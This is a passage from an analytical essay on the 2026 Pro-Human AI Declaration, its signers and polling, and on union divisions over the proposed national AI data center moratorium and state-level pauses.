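The AFL-CIO Tech Institute filled part of that gap with a supplemental statement, published with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. The Tech Institute supports the "spirit" of the principles and adds eight demands on behalf of workers. The Verge first named the AFL-CIO itself as a signer, based on information from the Future of Life Institute, but later corrected its story because the Tech Institute is a separate entity.

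The opening line of the New Orleans draft asked all signatories only to "agree with the spirit" of what followed, so endorsing its spirit was not in itself a way of holding back. Others also signed with reservations. The Project Liberty Institute, which works on technology and democracy, wrote that the provisions on liability and competition needed more detail before they could become policy.

The eight additions are better evidence of what the Tech Institute wants. A labor organization that thought the 33 principles protected workers would have had little need to write eight more. The supplement also leaves the Tech Institute's position on superintelligence vague. By endorsing the declaration's spirit, the Tech Institute endorses a moratorium as one item on a long list. It does not explain how much that item matters, what evidence of safety it would accept, or whether good terms for workers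 would change its mind.

Suppose Congress offered unions strong bargaining rights over AI at work in exchange for letting companies develop superintelligence. PauseAI, which signed the same declaration, would have to refuse. The Tech Institute could accept and say it had won the demands it wrote. It might also refuse, since a superintelligence could eventually leave unions with no jobs to bargain over, but signing the declaration doesn't commit it to either choice.

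### How many signed, and what voters were asked

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* had the backing of more than 40 organizations when it appeared on March 4, 2026. By early December, its website counted 313 organizations and 908 people. Anyone could add a name online, so the total is a weak measure of influence. An earlier list of signers, from April, includes the American Federation of Teachers alongside a travel website and a property company, and it lists several small groups twice. The individual signers include the economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, and a twelve-year-old worried about the future of the species.

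To show that the principles were popular, the Future of Life Institute ran a poll with the firm Tavern Research, and its *New Poll* (2026) reports the results. On February 19 and 20, 1,004 likely US voters answered online, with a margin of error of 4.7 percentage points. They chose one statement from each opposing pair, then rated individual principles.

Given the main pair of options, 80 percent preferred an approach that makes AI serve people, keeps humans in charge, protects children and privacy, and holds companies responsible for harm. Another 10 percent preferred one that favors fast progress, avoids heavy rules and lets markets decide what works. The first option had the support of 89 percent of Kamala Harris's voters and 73 percent of Trump's.

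An organization that campaigns for these principles chose the wording. The first option bundled many popular things together, so a voter who wanted protection for children but no limits on research had to choose either that or the option that avoided heavy rules altogether. The institute also reported no questions about what people would give up. Someone who likes human oversight might like it less if it delayed a cancer drug by two years.

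The question on superintelligence was more direct: 69 percent agreed that governments should prohibit it until there was scientific consensus and public support, and 9 percent disagreed. In a poll the institute released with its October statement, 64 percent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable, and only 5 percent supported the status quo of unregulated development. Tegmark concluded from the latter figure that 95 percent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". This doesn't follow, because people who want more regulation, or have no opinion, may still want their country to develop it first.

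People can also support a moratorium without fearing extinction. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who work on AI safety and who also signed the declaration. The foundation found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its worries about AI, below job losses and the effect on relationships. Most voters who back a moratorium may therefore have concerns closer to Gordon-Levitt's than to Bengio's. That would help explain why the institute put its main demand third on a list that also covers children, jobs and privacy.

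### Signing beside Steve Bannon

Some people objected more to the other signatories than to the text. Anil Dash, a technologist and writer, objected to signing beside Bannon, which no change to the wording could have resolved.

The objection has a good argument behind it, because people who sign together vouch for each other a little, whatever the text says. Bannon supports the mass deportation campaign in which federal agents have used facial recognition on the street. A group that works with immigrants could fairly ask why it should lend him respectability for the sake of principles he can drop whenever he likes. The declaration calls for liberty and privacy, but signers didn't have to agree on whose were under threat.

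The organizers' answer was partly that a broad coalition would put more pressure on lawmakers. Weingarten told Nguyen that her union could have put only limited pressure on them over child safety by itself, but that they would be much more nervous if other unions, religious organizations and "some allies on the other side of the aisle" joined in. The fight over preemption supports this, since a Republican senator from Tennessee was decisive. Javorsky repeatedly heard participants in New Orleans argue that nobody would have "the luxury of debating" their other differences if AI went badly wrong. Allen argued on democratic grounds that even ideological opponents deserve some say over a technology that will affect everyone.

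Javorsky's argument is persuasive if AI might soon end human control over the future, because almost any alliance is worth making to prevent that. It is much weaker for someone whose main concern is discrimination or surveillance, since those depend on who governs in the meantime. So the disagreement about Bannon is partly the old one over whether extinction or present harms matter more. Weingarten's argument depends on the allies wanting the same laws, whether or not AI threatens extinction.

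### Which AI-ethics groups signed

The institute did reach some groups that share the concerns of AI-ethics critics. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, the Tech Justice Law Project and TechEquity signed. So did the education fund of Demand Progress, whose AI adviser, Colin McGlynn, attended the meeting in New Orleans. According to his biography for the meeting, the group considers tension between "AI Ethics" and "AI Safety" counterproductive for both sides. Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation and a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, signed as an individual.

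The list from April does not include the best-known AI-ethics organizations, such as the Distributed AI Research Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League and the AI Now Institute, and none of the four "Stochastic Parrots" authors signed. Staff from two civil-liberties groups, the ACLU and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, participated in New Orleans, but neither the groups nor those staff members are on the list.

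Their absence is not necessarily a refusal, since large organizations can take months to approve a signature. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center for AI Safety did not sign as organizations either, although both are concerned about superintelligence and people from both signed. The conservative Heritage Foundation also had two people at the meeting and did not sign, so the declaration lost possible supporters on the right as well as the left.

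Still, the declaration offered AI-ethics critics much of what they had asked for since 2023, including liability, independent oversight and limits on concentrated power. More of them might have signed it if their only objection to the first pause letter had been that it omitted present harms. But none of the 33 principles mentions racial discrimination or the low-paid workers who label data and filter disturbing material, and both were central to the "Stochastic Parrots" authors' case. Adding a principle on each might have brought in some of these groups, but it might also have driven away some conservative supporters.

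### Whether the signers lobbied together

Some of the signers went on to work together. The Future of Life Institute signed the letter about workers that unions and their allies sent Congress in spring 2026. It also put as much as $8 million into an advertising campaign, "Protect What's Human", in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. As a charity, it could not endorse candidates in that year's elections. Five days after the declaration appeared, the institute announced that Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, had directed state agencies to work with it on training crisis counselors and collecting reports of harm from AI companions.

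The largest joint effort was the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on September 15, which the institute organized to press Congress to act faster. According to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage to promote curbs on AI* (2026), the speakers included religious leaders, Hollywood actors and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots. Senator Sanders, who is not on April's list of signers, spoke just before Bannon.

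Sanders and Bannon both attacked the power of technology companies but disagreed about China. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reported that Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with President Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to "quarantine" American AI from the Chinese Communist Party before turning to regulation at home. The declaration had avoided this dispute because none of its principles mentions China or any other country, but legislators can't avoid it. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, had rejected a moratorium that week because he thought it would let China overtake the United States. Sanders would address Johnson's concern with a treaty, and Bannon would cut off China's supply of chips, which might slow Chinese companies but would also make a treaty harder to negotiate.

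The same day, more than 50 organizations launched a permanent alliance called the Pro-Human AI Coalition, according to Project Liberty's *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026). The coalition plans to coordinate its members' work on state, federal and international policy. No union sits on its steering committee, which consists of the Future of Life Institute, Project Liberty, the philanthropic Omidyar Network, the nonprofit Ergo Impact and Mila, the research institute in Montréal.

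## The data center moratorium and the split among unions

When the Pro-Human AI Coalition launched in September 2026, unions were divided over whether the United States should keep building data centers, the warehouses of computers on which companies train and run AI models. In March, Senator Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had proposed a national moratorium on construction. Leaders of several large unions joined Sanders in criticizing the AI industry in April, while unions of electricians, plumbers and other building trades joined OpenAI in campaigning against moratoriums.

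### What the bill would pause

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would bar anyone from starting, continuing or upgrading an AI data center until Congress passes laws that meet a list of conditions. The bill covers any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale". It also covers sites that can draw more than 20 megawatts, roughly what 16,000 American homes use, if they have the dense racks or liquid cooling typical of AI computing. Sanders introduced it as S. 4214 on March 25, and Ocasio-Cortez's identical House version is H.R. 9442. The bill was unlikely to advance in either chamber, according to PBS News' *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026).

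The halt would last until new laws ensured that:

- the federal government reviews AI products before release, so that they do not threaten working families, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity";
- workers share the economic gains from AI, with policies to prevent job losses and to spread the companies' wealth;
- new data centers do not raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies, and they create union jobs and need the consent of the communities they affect.

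One of those laws would also have to end the moratorium expressly, so no agency could declare the conditions met.

The moratorium is conditional, but some of its conditions would amount to a ban if Congress took them literally. It is hard to build a large data center that does nothing to worsen climate change, and no policy is known to prevent all job losses from AI. In practice, Congress would decide whether its own laws met the conditions, and a later Congress could repeal the moratorium.

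### What would satisfy its supporters

The sponsors explained their reasons in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), an announcement from Senator Bernie Sanders's office. Sanders did not want a few billionaires to decide the future of the economy and humanity. Ocasio-Cortez complained about rising electric bills, sexual deepfakes of women and children, and immigration agents using AI for surveillance. According to the announcement, slowing AI development would also "give democracy a chance to catch up".

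Good evidence supports the complaint about bills, at least in the mid-Atlantic. PJM, which runs the power grid there, holds auctions to pay power plants for being available when demand peaks, and ordinary customers pay much of the cost. Forecasts of new data centers raise the auction price for everyone. PJM's independent monitor attributed $29.4 billion of the charges from the last four auctions, or 46 percent, to data centers, according to the Pennsylvania Governor's Office's *Executive Order 2026-05* (2026).

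Cheap power would therefore address one objection to data centers, and tax revenue might address another, but neither would do much about the rest.

| Objection | What might end it | Would cheap power or local tax revenue be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Higher electricity bills | Data centers pay for the power plants and lines they need | Cheap power would |
| Subsidies that drain public budgets | An end to tax breaks | Tax revenue would, if it exceeded the subsidy |
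| Water use, noise and dirty air | Recycled cooling water, cleaner generators, distance from homes | No, though some residents might accept money in exchange |
| Jobs lost to AI | Job guarantees or a share of the gains | No |
| Corporate power | Public control, or rules the companies cannot write | No |
| AI that nobody can control | Proof of safety, or a halt to training | No |

Many opponents hold several of these objections at once. In Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause New Hyperscale*, Mitch Jones of Food & Water Watch cited bills, water and air quality, and hoped that a pause would lead to "permanent protections". By November the group was also campaigning against advanced AI itself, so cheap power alone would not satisfy it. The professors' association AAUP published an article urging academic workers to help stop a data center in Ypsilanti, Michigan,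 because of its military connections, an objection that lower electric bills would not address.

The AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers* makes a more economic complaint, citing an Indiana utility's finding that data centers create a hundredth as many jobs per unit of power as other industries. It recommends fair labor requirements, which could improve those jobs but would not create many more.

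The industry has tried its own version of the concession test. Nichols (2026), in *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight*, reported on a poll of Ohioans by the American Infrastructure Alliance, a group that AI companies, investors and unions set up to oppose moratoriums. In the poll, 67 percent viewed data centers unfavorably and 18 percent favorably. Those numbers flipped when the data centers pledged to keep electricity cheap, create jobs and generate tax revenue.

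The result suggests that many Ohioans object mainly to the terms on which companies build data centers. But the poll's sponsor had an interest in that answer, and respondents may have assumed that companies would keep the pledge. Seven large AI companies have signed a pledge to pay for the power supply they need, but Pennsylvania's governor complained in his order that it was not binding.

### What the polls measured

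Other polls in 2026 found widespread and probably growing opposition.

| Date | Sponsor | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| March | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 49 percent opposed local data centers |
| May | Gallup | Nearly three-quarters opposed building them in their area |
| July | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 61 percent opposed local data centers |
| August | Heatmap Pro | 75 percent opposed them, most of those strongly |
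| October | Bowling Green State University | 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new construction |

The Annenberg and Heatmap figures come from Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026). Annenberg's two polls are the best evidence of a trend. Gallup's May figure was already higher than Annenberg's in July, probably because the pollsters worded their questions differently.

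Most of these polls asked about nearby data centers, so they cannot show how many people want to slow AI. Someone who uses a chatbot every day can still oppose a data center behind their house. Spotlight PA (2026) counted more than 800 groups in 49 states opposing some 1,500 planned data centers, and described the opposition as a "series of distinct fights" that looks like one movement only from a distance. Messersmith-Glavin, in *Everybody Hates Data Centers*, found anarchists, union activists, Indigenous organizers and disgruntled Trump supporters on the same side. These groups can all support a halt and still disagree about what should end it.

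### New York, Texas and Pennsylvania

States acted before Congress did. In April, Maine's legislature became the first to approve a statewide moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. New York's legislature passed a one-year moratorium on June 4, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*.

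Governor Kathy Hochul then issued a narrower order on July 14. It stops the state's environmental agency from granting discretionary permits to data centers of 50 megawatts or more until the state has studied their effects on the grid, water, air and nearby communities. Hochul expects the study to take about a year, but the law firm Foley & Lardner (2026) notes that the order sets no deadline. The order exempts some data centers, including those that mainly serve manufacturing or medical care.

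In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican who had recruited data centers for years, ordered an audit on August 3 and said no project could move forward until regulators finished it. *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (Texas Governor's Office, 2026) says companies had asked to connect projects needing 474 gigawatts, more than five times the record demand on the state's main grid. About 90 percent of the new requests were for data centers. Thornton and Warner (2026) told their law firm's clients in *Texas Gov. Abbott Directs Data Center Audit* that the grid's operator had paused its connection process in response. Regulators had to find out who owned each project, what subsidies it received, and whether it would supply its own power and water.

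Pennsylvania set terms for data center development instead of pausing it. Under Governor Josh Shapiro's order of August 18, developers of data centers above 25 megawatts can sign a binding agreement with the state on electricity costs, transparency, local jobs and pollution. Shapiro's office says the order makes agencies require every project to meet these standards, but under the order's text, a developer that does not sign can still apply for permits. The state would not start reviewing the application until the project had its local approvals, and the developer would lose access to a sales tax exemption. The order also bars state agencies from signing nondisclosure agreements about data centers, which had kept residents from learning what companies planned to build.

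None of the three governors made safer AI a condition. A company could satisfy New York's environmental study, Texas's audit and Pennsylvania's standards, then use the data center to automate office work or train a superintelligence. These measures overlap only with the last part of Sanders's list.

### Beside Sanders in April

In April Sanders held a press conference with the leaders of some of the country's largest unions. Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* describes it as part of an effort to push Congress for the moratorium. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, called the race to advance AI without protections "reckless and dangerous". Shawn Fain of the United Auto Workers (UAW) wanted working people to get their "fair share" of the profits. Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers wanted Congress to keep human beings in charge of society.

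In that account, only Sanders asked for the moratorium. Shuler, Fain and Weingarten all criticized how companies were developing and using AI, but a person can want guardrails or a fair share without wanting construction to stop. Their appearance beside him is therefore evidence that they shared his criticism of the industry, but not that they endorsed the bill.

Fain's complaint is about the terms on which technology is used. Bomey (2026) reports in *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* that he later objected to the idea that "technology should be used to reduce jobs and make more profits" and said it did not have to be that way. He has also argued for a 32-hour work week, which more productive machines could make easier to afford. A contract that shared the gains might satisfy him, whatever happened to data centers.

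Shuler had another reason to avoid the subject, because the AFL-CIO includes the electricians and plumbers who build data centers. At its convention in June, union leaders demanded significant regulation of AI but also saw opportunities for their members to build AI infrastructure, according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026). The federation has instead pushed for state laws on AI in the workplace, which all its affiliates can support.

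### Why the building trades oppose a pause

Data centers are giving construction unions more work than they have had in decades. In *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers*, Levy (2026) reported estimates that data centers provided at least 40 percent of the hours worked by building trades members in central Ohio. For one electricians' local around Washington, D.C., the share was at least half. A boilermakers' local in southwestern Pennsylvania had recruited no apprentices for four years, then took on a class of more than 200 as demand for power plants grew.

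Unions have also signed agreements with AI companies. In March, OpenAI announced a partnership with North America's Building Trades Unions, an umbrella group, to support union jobs and apprenticeships (Axios, *OpenAI bets on union labor to scale AI infrastructure*, 2026). In April, the same unions and Microsoft agreed to offer workers free AI courses (Axios, *Microsoft partners with construction unions on AI boom*, 2026). In Michigan, about 700 union members will build a $16 billion campus for OpenAI and Oracle under a project labor agreement, a contract that sets pay and conditions for everyone on a site (Obando, *Walbridge breaks ground on $16B Stargate data center*, 2026). If Congress passed Sanders's bill, work there would have to stop.

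The building trades do have terms. In the Pennsylvania Governor's Office's *A Model for the Nation* (2026), Brent Booker, president of the Laborers' International Union, endorsed Shapiro's order and listed five: project labor agreements, community benefits, sound environmental design, local hiring and no increase in anyone's power bill. Sanders's bill has similar provisions on nearly every point and explicitly requires project labor agreements. It goes further on local consent by letting communities reject a data center, whereas Booker asks developers to meet and work with them.

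Booker and Sanders disagree mostly about what should happen while Congress writes the rules. Construction workers are paid project by project, so a year without new data centers could cost an apprentice a year's wages, even if the resulting rules were excellent. Booker also argued that a moratorium would let China and other countries take the lead in AI.

Some unions have opposed stricter terms for data centers as well as moratoriums on them. Levy reported that they opposed Maine's moratorium, an Illinois proposal that would have required data centers to supply their own energy, and efforts to end Virginia's sales tax exemption. E&E News' *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules* quotes a leader of Virginia's building trades who asked, if lawmakers gave in to public pressure, "what can we build?" Pennsylvania State Senator Katie Muth said unions did not want to promote anything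 that would impede data centers. That makes their praise for Shapiro's standards less convincing, though different unions may have lobbied in different states.

Mark McManus, president of the plumbers and pipefitters, argued that refusing the work would accomplish nothing, because "the data centers would still be getting built". He also said his members worked on more than 90 percent of American data center projects. The two claims are hard to fully reconcile. Nonunion contractors could replace many of his members, since a trade association estimates that only about a third of the labor on these projects is union. But technology companies say they need hundreds of thousands more skilled workers, so a refusal by the plumbers would probably delay many projects even if it stopped none.

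Jacobin argues that construction unions could use their position to demand safety, job protection and a share of profits from AI companies, and so ally with people who oppose data centers. Such a deal would resemble the one West Coast dockworkers made in 1960, except that electricians would be bargaining partly for other people's jobs. Axios describes the partnerships with OpenAI and Microsoft as providing work and training for the trades' own members.

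The electricians' union published principles in March that called union labor "essential to the future of AI". The title of one news article, *Some Electricians Think Building Data Centers Is for Sellouts*, shows that some members disagree with their leaders.

### The American Infrastructure Alliance

On September 28, five construction unions and several of the companies paying for data centers started the American Infrastructure Alliance (2026), the group that polled Ohio. It describes itself as the first nationwide coalition of labor and business of its kind. Its backers include OpenAI, the investment firms Blackstone and SoftBank, and QTS, a data center company that Blackstone owns. The unions represent electricians, plumbers, sheet metal workers, insulators and iron workers.

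The alliance planned its first campaigns in Texas, Georgia, Ohio, Iowa, Pennsylvania, Indiana and South Carolina. According to Nichols, it wants to help officials write standards for data centers in 2027 and hopes to avoid moratoriums in return. Kenneth Cooper, president of the electricians' union, said that "blanket bans" would threaten good jobs.

The companies and unions in this coalition all want data centers built, so they agree on more than opposition. Each project gives companies workers who will argue for it at a hostile town meeting, and gives unions contracts. The arrangement could weaken if the companies hired nonunion labor to save money or ran out of data centers to build.

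Membership doesn't commit a union to OpenAI's views on AI itself. An Iron Workers council, for example, had supported SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that OpenAI opposed. A union can want to build data centers and also want the government to test the AI that runs in them.

The Teamsters, who are still campaigning against driverless trucks, have no similar reason to welcome AI. Arthur Wheaton, who studies labor at Cornell University, told Bomey that unions would never all agree because "one loses, the other might gain." The split fits what happened at the ports and in Hollywood, where unions accepted machines on terms that protected their current members. But the workers whose jobs AI threatens and those whose jobs it creates mostly belong to different unions, so no single contract can use one group's gains to compensate the other.

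### What the November elections changed

On November 3, local voters considered 41 measures on data centers and went against the industry on all but one, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). More than half of the measures were in Ohio. Voters in Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centers using more than 25 megawatts, and five other Ohio communities approved outright bans. A Wisconsin community will now require a public vote on any development costing more than $450 million. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects.

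Unlike Sanders's bill, an outright ban lists no conditions that would end it. But these bans apply to buildings in a particular town, and residents who voted for them may not object to AI. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, attributes the results to anger over utility costs and pollution, which Black environmental organizers had been fighting for years.

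The elections for state office may matter more. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) lists incoming governors who had called for a pause: Gina Hinojosa in Texas, Keisha Lance Bottoms in Georgia and Hannah Pingree in Maine. Hinojosa wanted a moratorium until the Texas legislature could pass restrictions. Democrats also won control of Georgia's utility commission for the first time since 1996.

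Ruddock cautions that statewide races rarely depend on one issue, and voters were also angry about prices and corruption. Still, Ruddock found that the industry's political groups achieved little with their spending. Build American AI, a group tied to the industry's largest political fund, had about $50 million in cash when it began campaigning for data centers in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026).

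### Whether a pause slows AI or moves it

A ban in one Ohio village does little to slow AI if the developer can build in the next county. New York's order has a similar weakness on a larger scale. Inside Climate News reported that the New York and New Jersey market had 657 megawatts of operating data centers at the end of 2025, compared with 11,275 in Virginia. Blocking a proposal also does not always prevent a data center, because many proposals were speculative. Reports put the number proposed in Pennsylvania at more than 100, but the state's environmental agency had received permit applications for only 20.

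Moving a project still takes time and money. Kambhammettu (2026), a construction manager at Amazon's cloud business, wrote in *Builders must be part of the response to data center opposition* that local opposition increasingly added to costs and the risk of delay. A few large states acting together would have a much greater effect, because companies cannot easily replace the land and power available in Texas and Georgia. If Hinojosa and Bottoms carry out their proposals, the pauses could begin to slow the national growth of computing power.

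Sanders's bill is meant to prevent companies from moving at all. It would apply in every state and ban exports of chips and other hardware for AI data centers to any country without comparable laws. That would close off many foreign sites, but countries could still use chips that the United States does not control. Companies could also keep training models in the data centers they already have. The bill bars "upgrading" those data centers but does not define the term. Server racks count as part of a data center, so replacing old chips with faster ones might be illegal.

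This limits what existential-risk critics would gain from the pause. The bill borrows heavily from them. Its findings quote Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will "wipe us out", and the Future of Life Institute's 2023 pause letter and superintelligence statement. Being quoted did not commit any of them to supporting the bill. Progressive Secretary's *Tell Congress to pass the “Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act”* names four groups campaigning for it, including Demand Progress. None of the four is an existential-risk group, though the list is incomplete.

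A construction freeze would not stop training, which is what PauseAI wants, but it would help by limiting how much computing power companies could add. The condition that products must not threaten humanity's future might help more, but it calls for a review before release, and a dangerous model could escape control before then. Sanders's later bill to ban superintelligence addresses that fear more directly.

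Many local opponents of a data center, such as families worried about noise or a dry well, get what they want if it is built 200 miles away instead. The move doesn't help an office worker afraid of losing a job to AI or someone who fears human extinction from AI. The electricians' union might lose work in one town and gain it in another, which is one reason it can tolerate local rules more easily than a national halt.
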